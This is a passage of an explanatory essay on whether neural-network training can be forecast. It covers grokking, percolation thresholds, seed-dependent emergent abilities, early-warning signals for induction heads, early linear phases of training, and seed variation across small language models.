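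Some of their other measures require less knowledge of the network's method. One records how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those are, but it rises sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss is already dropping. The sum of the squared weights requires no knowledge of the method and falls throughout circuit formation. However, they give no rule for using this fall to predict when the network will generalise.

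Understanding the mechanism can still help predict whether a network will generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. Memorising needs more weight for every additional example, while a general rule does not, so the generalising circuit should win only above a critical amount of data. Experiments confirmed two new effects predicted from this explanation. A network that has generalised goes back to memorising if its training continues on too little data, and networks trained on close to the critical amount generalise only partly. These predictions don't cover when a network will generalise.

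A rule also takes less information to describe than a table of answers. Each answer modulo 113 carries about 6.8 bits, so the answers to Nanda and colleagues' 3,831 training pairs take about 26,000 bits to store, whereas the rule for addition fits on one line. *Complexity dynamics of learning systems* (DeMoss, 2025) develops a measure of a network's complexity based on this idea and on lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail. The measure shows a phase transition in networks that suddenly generalise after memorising. Researchers can compute it without knowing what method a network will learn. But a transition in complexity can forecast generalisation only if it comes early enough and does not also occur in runs that never generalise, and the finding alone does not establish either.

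### A threshold calculated from the data

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) tried to use the structure of the training data to calculate a transition in learning. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which, as in English, a man can walk but a telephone can't. Its 900 entities and 18,000 properties belong to ten classes of equal size. The network learned the grammar in about 100 steps, and at around 1,000 it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Later, it began to generalise about which descriptions suit which entities, including pairs it had not seen.

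To explain this last step, they draw a dot for every entity and property in a class, and a line between any two dots that are paired in the training text. Percolation theory is the study of how such lines connect dots into clusters. With few lines, there are many small clusters. Once the number of lines passes a threshold, one cluster quickly grows to contain a large share of the dots. They propose that the network can then infer that two members of a class belong together even if they are never paired in the text.

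One can find the threshold from a short argument. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the probability that any given line is present. An entity then has about pK lines and a property about pE. A chain of lines tends to continue if the product of these numbers exceeds 1, so the threshold is

p = 1/√(EK).

For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this is about 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs, or roughly 402 lines.

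The number of pairs in the training text grows with the number of steps. With a fixed number of entities, the transition should therefore come after a number of steps proportional to √K, where K is the number of properties, so four times as many properties should make it twice as late. Lubana and colleagues found this pattern in two measures of whether the network matched descriptions to entities correctly. But when the task was to put scrambled sentences in order, the transition point grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties make it eight times as late. They left the explanation for future work.

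The researchers proposed the model after seeing the delays, and they checked it against the same runs. Predicting the transition in new runs would be a stricter test. The formula also gives only the proportion by which the transition moves, so a forecaster needs at least one completed run to convert it into a number of steps.

### Abilities that appear in only some seeds

Even a correct theory of the data might not predict what a single run will do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, those that handled the longer numbers well and those that largely failed. Larger networks were more likely to succeed, and this probability rose gradually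 over most of the range of sizes.

Researchers usually train only one network of each size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that networks of five increasing sizes have success probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If one network of each size is trained, there is a 57% chance that the smaller ones all fail and the larger ones all succeed, which looks like a sharp threshold. Different random seeds may put that threshold at a different size. There is also a 41% chance that some network succeeds while a larger one fails. The most common result switches from failure to success as the probability passes 50%, even though the average improves steadily with size.

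The probability sometimes changes abruptly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, successful networks appeared suddenly at a depth of three layers, but most networks succeeded only at larger sizes. A network may need some minimum size to learn a task at all, and researchers who ran only one network at each size would overestimate that minimum.

Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a pre-trained language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its last layers with random weights 80 times and trained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions learned to answer in the required format and others scored almost zero. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 versions scored around chance or better. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss on the questions, so right-or-wrong scoring did not create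 them. The training loss, however, had a smooth distribution across versions, with a single peak. A forecast of the average loss can therefore be accurate for every seed without predicting which networks will have the ability.

### Signals that might give a warning

Judging by physics, only some sudden changes have warning signs. Before certain transitions, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances and its fluctuations grow. But very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point, with little sign of when the first crystal will form. Nobody knows in advance which kind of transition a network will undergo.

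Researchers have nevertheless proposed many warning signals for grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of grokking measurements, cites about a dozen, based on properties ranging from the sharpness of the loss to the topology of the network's internal signals. A useful warning signal has to rise before most jumps but not in runs without one.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of two training steps matters. The computer takes a step on one batch of examples and then on another, repeats both steps in the opposite order and compares the resulting weights. Xu's networks learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In 11 of the 12 runs that generalised, the difference between the weights rose beforehand. On a second task, it did so in all 15.

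Xu fitted the warning time on the first task as 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network generalises. Someone watching a run doesn't know T, so they can't use the formula directly to forecast it. The formula also fails for slow runs, because it gives a warning time longer than the run itself once T exceeds about 39,000. Xu's slowest run took about 115,000 steps. At slow learning rates, the signal came in the first 3 to 10% of the time before the jump, which is very early but does little to narrow down when the jump will happen.

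*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts when the jump to generalisation will happen from spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly variation is spread over many directions. It reports an average error of 3.21% for seeds left out of the fit, but this is the error one step before the jump, when always predicting "at the next step" would give no error. Over the whole period before the jump, spectral entropy explains only about half of the variation in the remaining time.

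Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, counted false alarms as well. At each step they recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers for 100 training examples. They then fitted a simple linear rule to the way these probabilities changed over a short period, and raised an alarm if the rule's error exceeded ten times its usual level twice in a row. They tested this on 17 runs of modular addition with new seeds, of which five generalised late and 12 did not:

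| Alarm rule | Late jumps detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual error, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

The middle rule gave a median warning of 1,068 steps. But only four of its ten alarms were correct, so an alarm raised the probability of a late jump from 29% to 40%. On another set of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and detected no jumps. Past runs may better predict when a network will generalise. At the main setting, networks in the original runs generalised at step 3,398 on average, with a spread of 361.

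### Forecasts with dates, misses and false alarms

The most thorough test so far is a single-author preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). Howe studied the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Induction heads depend on another part that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the appearance of that part as an early warning that they would form.

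Thirty small transformers with identical settings but different seeds acquired the copying ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before the ability in all 30 runs, with a median warning of 975 steps, and it predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs acquired the ability. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast interval about 300 steps wide, which contained the correct step in all 15 of the other runs. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

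To measure false alarms, Howe set up training runs in which the ability could not form, either because the text had no repetition to copy or because the network had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where copying was impossible. An alarm that also required early signs of copying in the network's behaviour gave no false alarms in either language.

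Howe set the forecasting rules before testing them on new settings. The forecast interval contained the step at which the ability appeared in all ten runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in nine of ten with a different language. However, halving the step size more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability. Howe then replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, forecasting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The new rule was correct in all five runs of a further test, but it is less precise. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 gives an interval from step 5,550 to step 6,800. Howe recorded the rules in advance in a public repository, but not with an independent registry.

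The results for grokking itself were mixed. *Omnigrok* (2022) had found weaker grokking in networks that recognise handwritten digits, using a slightly unusual set-up. On networks of this kind, Howe's best forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. But it failed when Howe changed the training so that the overall size of the weights no longer tracked progress. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5% of runs. Some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful ones did before they generalised. Another signal had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a new test it raised false alarms and mostly detected Howe's changes to the training.

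### Hidden or irreducible?

In Nanda and colleagues' network, accuracy and test loss did not show that the jump was coming. The circuit behind it had been forming for thousands of steps, and two measures of the outputs tracked its growth. A sudden change in test accuracy is therefore no evidence that the underlying process is sudden, let alone irreducible. Even linear networks whose training follows an exact formula have long plateaus followed by rapid learning.

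Researchers can see the circuit grow without knowing when it will take over. Howe's attempt failed on modular arithmetic, so nobody has yet shown a reliable early warning for the task in which grokking is best understood. The timing may depend on details that only the run reveals, or researchers may not have found the right quantity to measure. We can't tell from a failed search which explanation is right, just as we can't for rule 30.

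The successful alarms also save little computation. Howe's typically came after 84% of the steps leading up to the ability, so they are more useful as warnings. Forecasting from the training settings takes less computation. Howe cites an equation by Aoyama and Wilcox that uses these settings and simple statistics of the text to predict when induction heads form. The equation gives the same step for every seed, but in Howe's 30 runs a single well-chosen prediction, step 6,525, would have been within 875 steps of every result.

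In modular addition, the end of a successful run is the easiest part to predict. Anyone who knows that the network will generalise can write down its answers to all 12,769 sums before training starts. It is much harder to predict the step at which the network will start giving those answers.

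## What the first steps from a near-empty start reveal

A reliable forecast from the first few per cent of a run would save far more computation than Howe's late alarms. A network is also simplest at the start. Its small random weights contain no information about the task, so any structure it has later must come from the data, the training rule and chance. A simple start can still lead to disorder, as it does when rule 30 starts from a single black cell. But for some networks, one can calculate the first part of a run without carrying it out.

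Researchers use "early" for different periods. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists definitions from 10 to 100 passes through the data for image classifiers, and from 30% to 50% of training for language models. Some of the results below concern only the first few hundred steps.

### A network that begins as a linear model

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer at first makes almost the same predictions as a linear model. With d numbers in each input x and m hidden neurons, the network's output is

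f(x) = (1/√m) Σ v_k φ(w_k·x/√d),

where φ is a non-linear function such as tanh or ReLU. Half of the neurons start with random weights. The other half start as copies with the sign of v reversed, so the output is exactly zero at the start. If only the weights w change during training, the matching linear model is

g(x) = (ζ b·x + νb₀)/√d.

The constants ζ and ν depend only on φ and the spread of the inputs, so one can calculate them in advance. The coefficients b and b₀ start at zero, and gradient descent trains them on the same data with the same step size r.

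The theorem covers all steps up to a constant times (d ln d)/r. Over this period, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is very likely to be small, and it shrinks as d grows. The conditions are:

- The width and the number of examples are both at least about d^(1 + α), for some fixed α between 0 and ¼.
- The inputs average zero and are a linear mixture of independent numbers that rarely take extreme values.
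- The correct answers lie between −1 and 1, but can otherwise be anything.
- The step size is much smaller than d.

When the weights v change too, the linear model needs an extra term that depends on the length of x, and for some functions φ the network must be wider. Even so, the result requires much less width than the infinite-width limit does. The network can have far fewer neurons than training examples, and its features can change later in the run.

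The proof compares the neural tangent kernels of the two models. At a random start, the network's kernel depends mainly on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. Random high-dimensional inputs have almost equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular. With d = 10,000, for example, the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.01. A smooth function is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so the network's kernel is nearly linear in x·x′, like the kernel of a linear model.

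The linear model's remaining error shrinks by a constant factor about every d/r steps. If the inputs vary comparably in all directions, the model therefore nearly finishes learning within the guaranteed period, and the network follows it almost all the way to the best linear fit.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a network with 50 inputs and 256 hidden neurons. For the first 1,000 steps, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable losses and gave indistinguishable outputs on individual test examples. The network then kept improving, while the linear model had reached its best fit. The network has 13,056 weights, and the linear model has about 50. Because the linear model uses least squares, one can calculate its coefficients at any chosen step by repeated squaring, without going through each earlier step.

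The agreement also lasted for about 1,000 steps in networks with four hidden layers that learned to distinguish small photographs of cats and horses. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, and photographs don't meet its condition on the inputs, so this is experimental evidence that the simple phase is more general than the theorem proves.

### Simple statistics before complicated ones

In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues found experimentally that a linear function could account for almost all of a network's early performance. Hu and colleagues wanted to explain this result.

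Language models seem to begin with simple statistics too. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites Chang and Bergen's finding that these models first rely mainly on how often each token occurs and only gradually learn to use context. Counting tokens is enough to calculate the loss of a model that predicts from these frequencies alone. Suppose a language has four words, which make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of all text. A model that gives them equal probabilities has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that uses their frequencies as its probabilities has a loss of about 1.21. A real model's loss may not level off at the frequency-only value, because the model may start using context before it has learned all the frequencies.

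### Estimating the best linear fit from too little data

One can also estimate how good the best linear fit is before having enough data to find it. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, showed that on the order of √d examples are enough to estimate what fraction of the variance in the labels a linear function of d features can explain. Finding the function takes on the order of d examples.

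The reason is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The coefficients β of the best linear function are then the average of yx, where y is the label and x the list of features. With few examples, the estimate of each coefficient is mostly noise. But the explained variance is a single number, the squared length of β. For two different examples i and j, the product

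y_i y_j (x_i·x_j)

has exactly this average, because the examples are independent. From n examples one can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the noise averages out quickly. If the labels have variance 1, the standard error is about √(2d)/n. With a million features and 30,000 examples, that is about 0.05, although 30,000 examples are far too few to estimate a million coefficients.

The saving is smaller if the features are correlated in an unknown way. Kong and Valiant's method then needs up to about d^(1 − √ε) examples to estimate the variance of the noise to within ε. For ε = 0.01 this is d^0.9, or about 250,000 examples for a million features, ignoring constant factors. They get similar results for the error rate of the best linear classifier.

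Combined with the theorem on early training, such an estimate could in principle forecast the loss at which a network's linear phase ends, but not what happens afterwards. Suppose the inputs are independent values of +1 or −1. In one data set the label is (x₁ + x₂x₃)/2, and in another it is (x₁ + c)/2, where c is a new coin toss for each example, also +1 or −1. A linear function explains half the variance in both, because the product x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with every single input. With many inputs and enough examples, two networks trained on these data sets should have nearly the same loss throughout the linear phase. Later, the first network can learn the product and predict new examples almost perfectly, but the second can never learn to predict the coin tosses.

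### When a slow start rules out a fast finish

Someone who sees slow progress at the beginning may want to know whether it can suddenly accelerate. The linguist Elliott Moreton (2018), in *Conditions on abruptness in a gradient-ascent Maximum Entropy learner*, proved that it can't in one model of how people learn which sound sequences their language allows. The model scores each possible word on a fixed list of constraints, such as whether it ends in two consonants. If c_i(x) is word x's score on constraint i, its total score is h(x) = Σ w_i c_i(x), and the model gives it a probability proportional to e^(h(x)). During training, each weight changes at the rate

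dw_i/dt = (average of c_i over the training words) − (average of c_i under the model).

In a test, the model chooses between a legal word and an illegal one. Moreton measures its performance by the log-odds of a correct choice, which is the difference between the two words' total scores.

If all the weights start at zero, the average log-odds never improves faster than at the beginning. This theorem assumes that the weights change continuously, in response to all the training words at once, and that nothing penalises large weights. The training and test words must also match in a particular way, as they do when the training words are equally frequent legal words and the test uses random pairs of one legal and one illegal word.

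To prove this, let G be the vector of gaps on the right-hand side of the update rule, and let U be the vector of differences between the legal and illegal test words' average scores on each constraint. The log-odds improves at the rate G·U, which can't exceed the length of G times the length of U. At the start, the rate equals this product because the matching condition makes G and U point in the same direction. After that, U stays the same and G never gets longer, so the rate can't rise above its initial value.

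Starting with weights near zero gives almost the same result as starting at exactly zero, because when two such learners start close together, their weights never move further apart. For example, with nine constraints that each score a word 0 or 1, a learner whose weights start a distance of 0.1 from zero always has log-odds within 0.3 of those of a learner that starts at zero.

Large initial weights can produce a sudden improvement. Moreton gives an example with two legal and two illegal words and one constraint for each word. The legal words start with weights of 6 and −6, and the illegal ones with 0. One legal word is then about 400 times as probable as either illegal word, the other is about 1/400 as probable, and the average log-odds is zero. This average improves at a rate of only about 0.005 at first, but calculating the course of training shows that the rate later reaches about 0.2.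 With initial weights of zero, the rate would have started at 0.5. Large weights don't produce a sudden improvement when the illegal words also start at 6 and −6.

So if this model correctly describes a learner who is slow at first and then improves suddenly, that learner must have started with weights far from zero, because of earlier learning or an innate bias. This inference fails for deeper networks. In Saxe and colleagues' two-layer linear network, small initial weights lead to a plateau followed by rapid learning. Whether a flat learning curve from a near-zero start rules out later acceleration therefore depends on the system.

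### How luck determines the waiting time

In many tasks, a network makes no visible progress until it has found roughly the right direction. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, calculated how long this takes when a learner must find one unknown direction in N dimensions. The learner's guess and the right answer are both vectors of length 1, and their overlap m is 1 if they match and 0 if they are perpendicular. In many dimensions, a random guess is almost perpendicular to the right answer, so m starts at about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for N = 10,000.

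The learner uses each example for one step and then discards it. On average, a small overlap grows at a rate proportional to m^(k − 1), where k is a whole number that Ben Arous and colleagues call the information exponent. It is the lowest power of m that appears in the average loss near m = 0. If k is 1, the growth rate is constant at first. For k = 2 and k = 3, choosing suitable units of time gives

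dm/dt = m and dm/dt = m².

If the overlap m starts at m₀, it reaches 1 after time ln(1/m₀) when k = 2 and 1/m₀ − 1 when k = 3. These formulas leave out a slowdown near m = 1, but almost all the time passes while m is small. Halving m₀ from 0.01 to 0.005 increases the time only from about 4.6 to 5.3 when k = 2, but doubles it from about 100 to 200 when k = 3.

The initial overlap is roughly a normally distributed number divided by √N, so one can calculate how the waiting times vary over seeds. For N = 10,000 and starts with a positive overlap, they are:

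| Growth rate | Fastest 5% take at most | Median | Slowest 5% take at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| m² | 50 | 147 | 1,594 |

The distribution doesn't show where a given run will fall, because calculating m₀ requires knowing the answer the learner is trying to find. The early loss doesn't help either, because at an overlap of m = 0.01 it differs from its value at zero overlap by an amount proportional to m^k, which is 0.0001 for k = 2 and 0.000001 for k = 3.

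In a real run, the randomness of the examples also moves the overlap. After T examples with a step size of r, these random movements add up to about r√T/N. The steps must be small enough to keep this total below m₀, and smaller steps make learning slower. The number of examples needed to find the direction then grows roughly as N for k = 1, N ln N for k = 2 and N² for k = 3. For N = 3,000, these are 3,000, about 24,000 and 9 million, ignoring constant factors and some further logarithms. If k is at least 2, nearly all the examples go into the initial search, because once the overlap is substantial, the rest takes a number of examples proportional to N.

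A small change to the task can change the exponent. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and each answer is a known function of z, the inner product of the input and the unknown direction. For the function z³, k is 1, because z³ is correlated with z. For z³ − 3z, the correlation with z is zero, because z⁴ and 3z² both average 3. This function isn't correlated with z² either, so k is 3.

Ben Arous and colleagues illustrated the role of chance with four runs for each of two functions in 3,000 dimensions. Runs from random starts did not follow a common curve during the search, even though they all had the same settings. When the overlap started at 0.5, all the runs stayed close to the curve calculated from the average loss. The beginning is therefore the hard part to forecast, and a forecaster who waits until the overlap is visible can predict the rest well.

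### Fifty runs of small language models

To find out how much chance matters in language models, van der Wal and colleagues trained models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, which gave ten seeds for each size. The seed set the initial weights and the shuffling and packing of the text. Each run took 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens, and they saved 154 checkpoints from each run, including 11 from the first 512 steps.

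Some changes came at about the same time in models of every size. Around step 1,000, their answers, near-random until then, began to get more accurate. According to earlier work, induction heads also form at about this point. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the models' internal signals gained information about grammar and meaning, and then changed more slowly. The paper calls steps 1,000 to 10,000 the initial phase and steps 10,000 to 100,000 the critical phase, although by its own measures most learning happens in the initial phase.

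This information developed similarly across sizes, with a correlation of 0.99. But all the runs used the same schedule, in which the step size rose until about step 2,000 and then fell. The speed at which the internal signals changed roughly followed the step size. The common timing may therefore come partly from the schedule, and a different schedule could change when the phases occur.

Models trained from different seeds can also agree for an uninteresting reason. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the models' answers to multiple-choice questions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. The researchers suspect the models agreed most when they all gave the same wrong default answer. If so, the early agreement would be little help in predicting how similar the trained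 models would be.

The researchers also looked for phases in the weights themselves. They calculated summary statistics for every saved version, such as the overall size of the weights, and used a standard statistical method to assign each version to one of five states. Most runs passed through the states in order. *PolyPythias* gives these average steps for the transitions, leaving out two unusual runs of the largest model:

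| Parameters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

The paper's text places the first three transitions earlier than this. At each of the four smaller sizes, the seeds differed by only a few thousand steps. In the largest model, the spread of the first three transitions was more than 20,000 steps, even excluding the two unusual runs.

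Those two runs had sudden spikes in their loss and much lower final scores. Long before the scores fell, their weights had begun to develop abnormally. Both runs entered the third state too early, went straight from it to the fifth, then fell back to earlier states as their performance dropped. On the way to the fifth state, the weight matrices began to stretch some directions much more than others. This difference later collapsed at the same time as the scores.

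These signs did not produce an early forecast, although they seem to offer an early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues counted how many saved versions of a run fell into each state and used the counts to predict its final score. For the largest model, the counts accounted for 99% of the variation between seeds, mainly by separating the two bad runs from the other eight. For the other sizes, the figure ranged from 3% to 75%. The five counts always add up to the same total, so only four can vary freely. With ten runs, four meaningless inputs would account for about 44% of the variation on average, so most of these results are weak evidence.

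More importantly, the prediction used the complete run. The researchers needed at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84%, for a reliable forecast. They had also identified the abnormal pattern after seeing which runs failed. However, the states fitted to the models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters also distinguished the two bad runs of the largest model. Researchers may thus be able to use small models to learn which patterns to watch for in a larger one.

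### The first 500 steps of an image classifier

The weights of an image classifier change fastest at the start of training. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) recorded the first 4,000 of about 64,000 steps in a 20-layer network learning to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. In the first ten steps, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. The gradients then shrank to a minimum at about step 200 and levelled off by step 500. Accuracy reached 55% after 400 steps, nearly 80% after 2,000, and 91.5% at the end.

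They then asked whether one could reach the state at step 500 without training, for example by drawing random weights with the right statistics. To test this, they used smaller networks, which are more sensitive to how training starts. They made them as follows:

1. Train the full network to the end.
2. Remove the 20% of weights closest to zero.
3. Return the remaining weights to the values they had at an earlier step.
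4. Train again and repeat.

After eight rounds of pruning, 16.8% of the weights remain. Such a network matched the full network's accuracy if its weights were reset to their values at step 500 or later, but not if they were reset to their initial values. The pruned network's accuracy therefore depends on something that happens in the first 500 steps.

Simple summaries of the step-500 weights did not capture what made them useful. When Frankle and colleagues shuffled these weights within each layer, which preserves their distribution, the small network did no better than with its original random weights. Keeping only the signs from step 500 also failed. The network could tolerate random noise in every weight of about half the spread of the initial weights, or slightly more, so each weight had to be close to its step-500 value but not exact. Frankle and colleagues concluded that attempts to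 jump directly to the step-500 state were unlikely to succeed.

Other routes also led to a suitable state, but they took longer. The network could first learn to recognise how far an image had been rotated, which requires no labels, or learn the correct labels from blurred images. Either task took 40 passes through the data, 32 times as many as the 1.25 that normal training needs to achieve the same result. Training on random labels did not work at all.

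These findings concern weights rather than predictions, so they are compatible with a simple linear phase. If later training depends on details of the weights, a forecaster who predicts the early outputs correctly may still lack the information needed to continue the run.

### Rare outcomes and small numbers of seeds

Even if every run in a sample goes well, the next may not. If an event has probability p, the chance that it occurs in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest probability that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

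p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is about 26% after 10 runs without the event and about 6% after 50. It falls below 1% only after 299 such runs.

The 50 language-model runs therefore provide little information about rare failures. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters failed, so the probability of failure at that size could be between about 3% and 56% at 95% confidence. At each of the smaller sizes, where no run failed, it could still be as high as 26%. Combining the 40 runs of smaller models lowers this limit to about 7%, but this assumes that size doesn't affect the probability. It is also unclear whether the largest model is less stable than the others, because two failures placed at random among the 50 runs would both be in models of the same size about 18% of the time.

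More seeds would narrow these ranges, but only for runs with the same data and settings. Changing the step size, for example, can make a stable recipe fail.

### Same beginning, different end

More early measurements don't always help, because two systems can behave almost identically at first and differ later. Suppose an overlap m starts at 0.01 and grows at the rate m in one task and 100m² in another. Both rates are 0.01 at the start. After a time of 0.1, the overlaps are 0.01105 and 0.01111, a difference of about 0.5%. Yet the first reaches 1 at time 4.6 and the second at 0.99. If the early measurements are accurate to only 1%, they fit both forecasts, and choosing between them requires knowing which growth law applies.

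The final states can also differ. Ben Arous and colleagues consider a learner that fits its data with a slightly wrong function. In their example, the average loss is a constant minus (am² + bm⁴), where m is the overlap. With a = 1 and b = 0, the loss keeps falling until the overlap reaches 1. With a = 1 and b = −1, the loss is lowest at an overlap of about 0.71, and the learner stays there. But at an overlap of 0.01, the slopes of the two losses differ by only 0.02%, so the search for the right direction takes almost exactly as long in both cases.

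Extrapolating from an early record therefore requires an assumption about the mechanism. The assumption can come from a theorem, as for the linear phase, or from completed runs of similar systems. Simply extending the curve can mislead for networks that grok, because their test accuracy can stay flat for most of a run that eventually succeeds.

Past runs may show a strong correlation between early and final results, but it holds only for runs like those in the sample. Among runs with the same schedule, those with a lower loss halfway through may reliably finish with a lower loss. If some runs reduce their step size sooner, the relationship can reverse. As in Luo and colleagues' formula, an early reduction lowers the loss for a while but slows later progress, so the run that was ahead can finish behind.

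Model size can have a similar effect. In van der Wal and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose quickly at every size after step 1,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, it fell in all but the largest model, and most in the smallest. Earlier work attributes the decline to small models having too few internal dimensions to represent the probabilities of all the tokens in their vocabulary. A forecaster who had seen only the 410-million-parameter runs would have expected the smaller models to keep improving.
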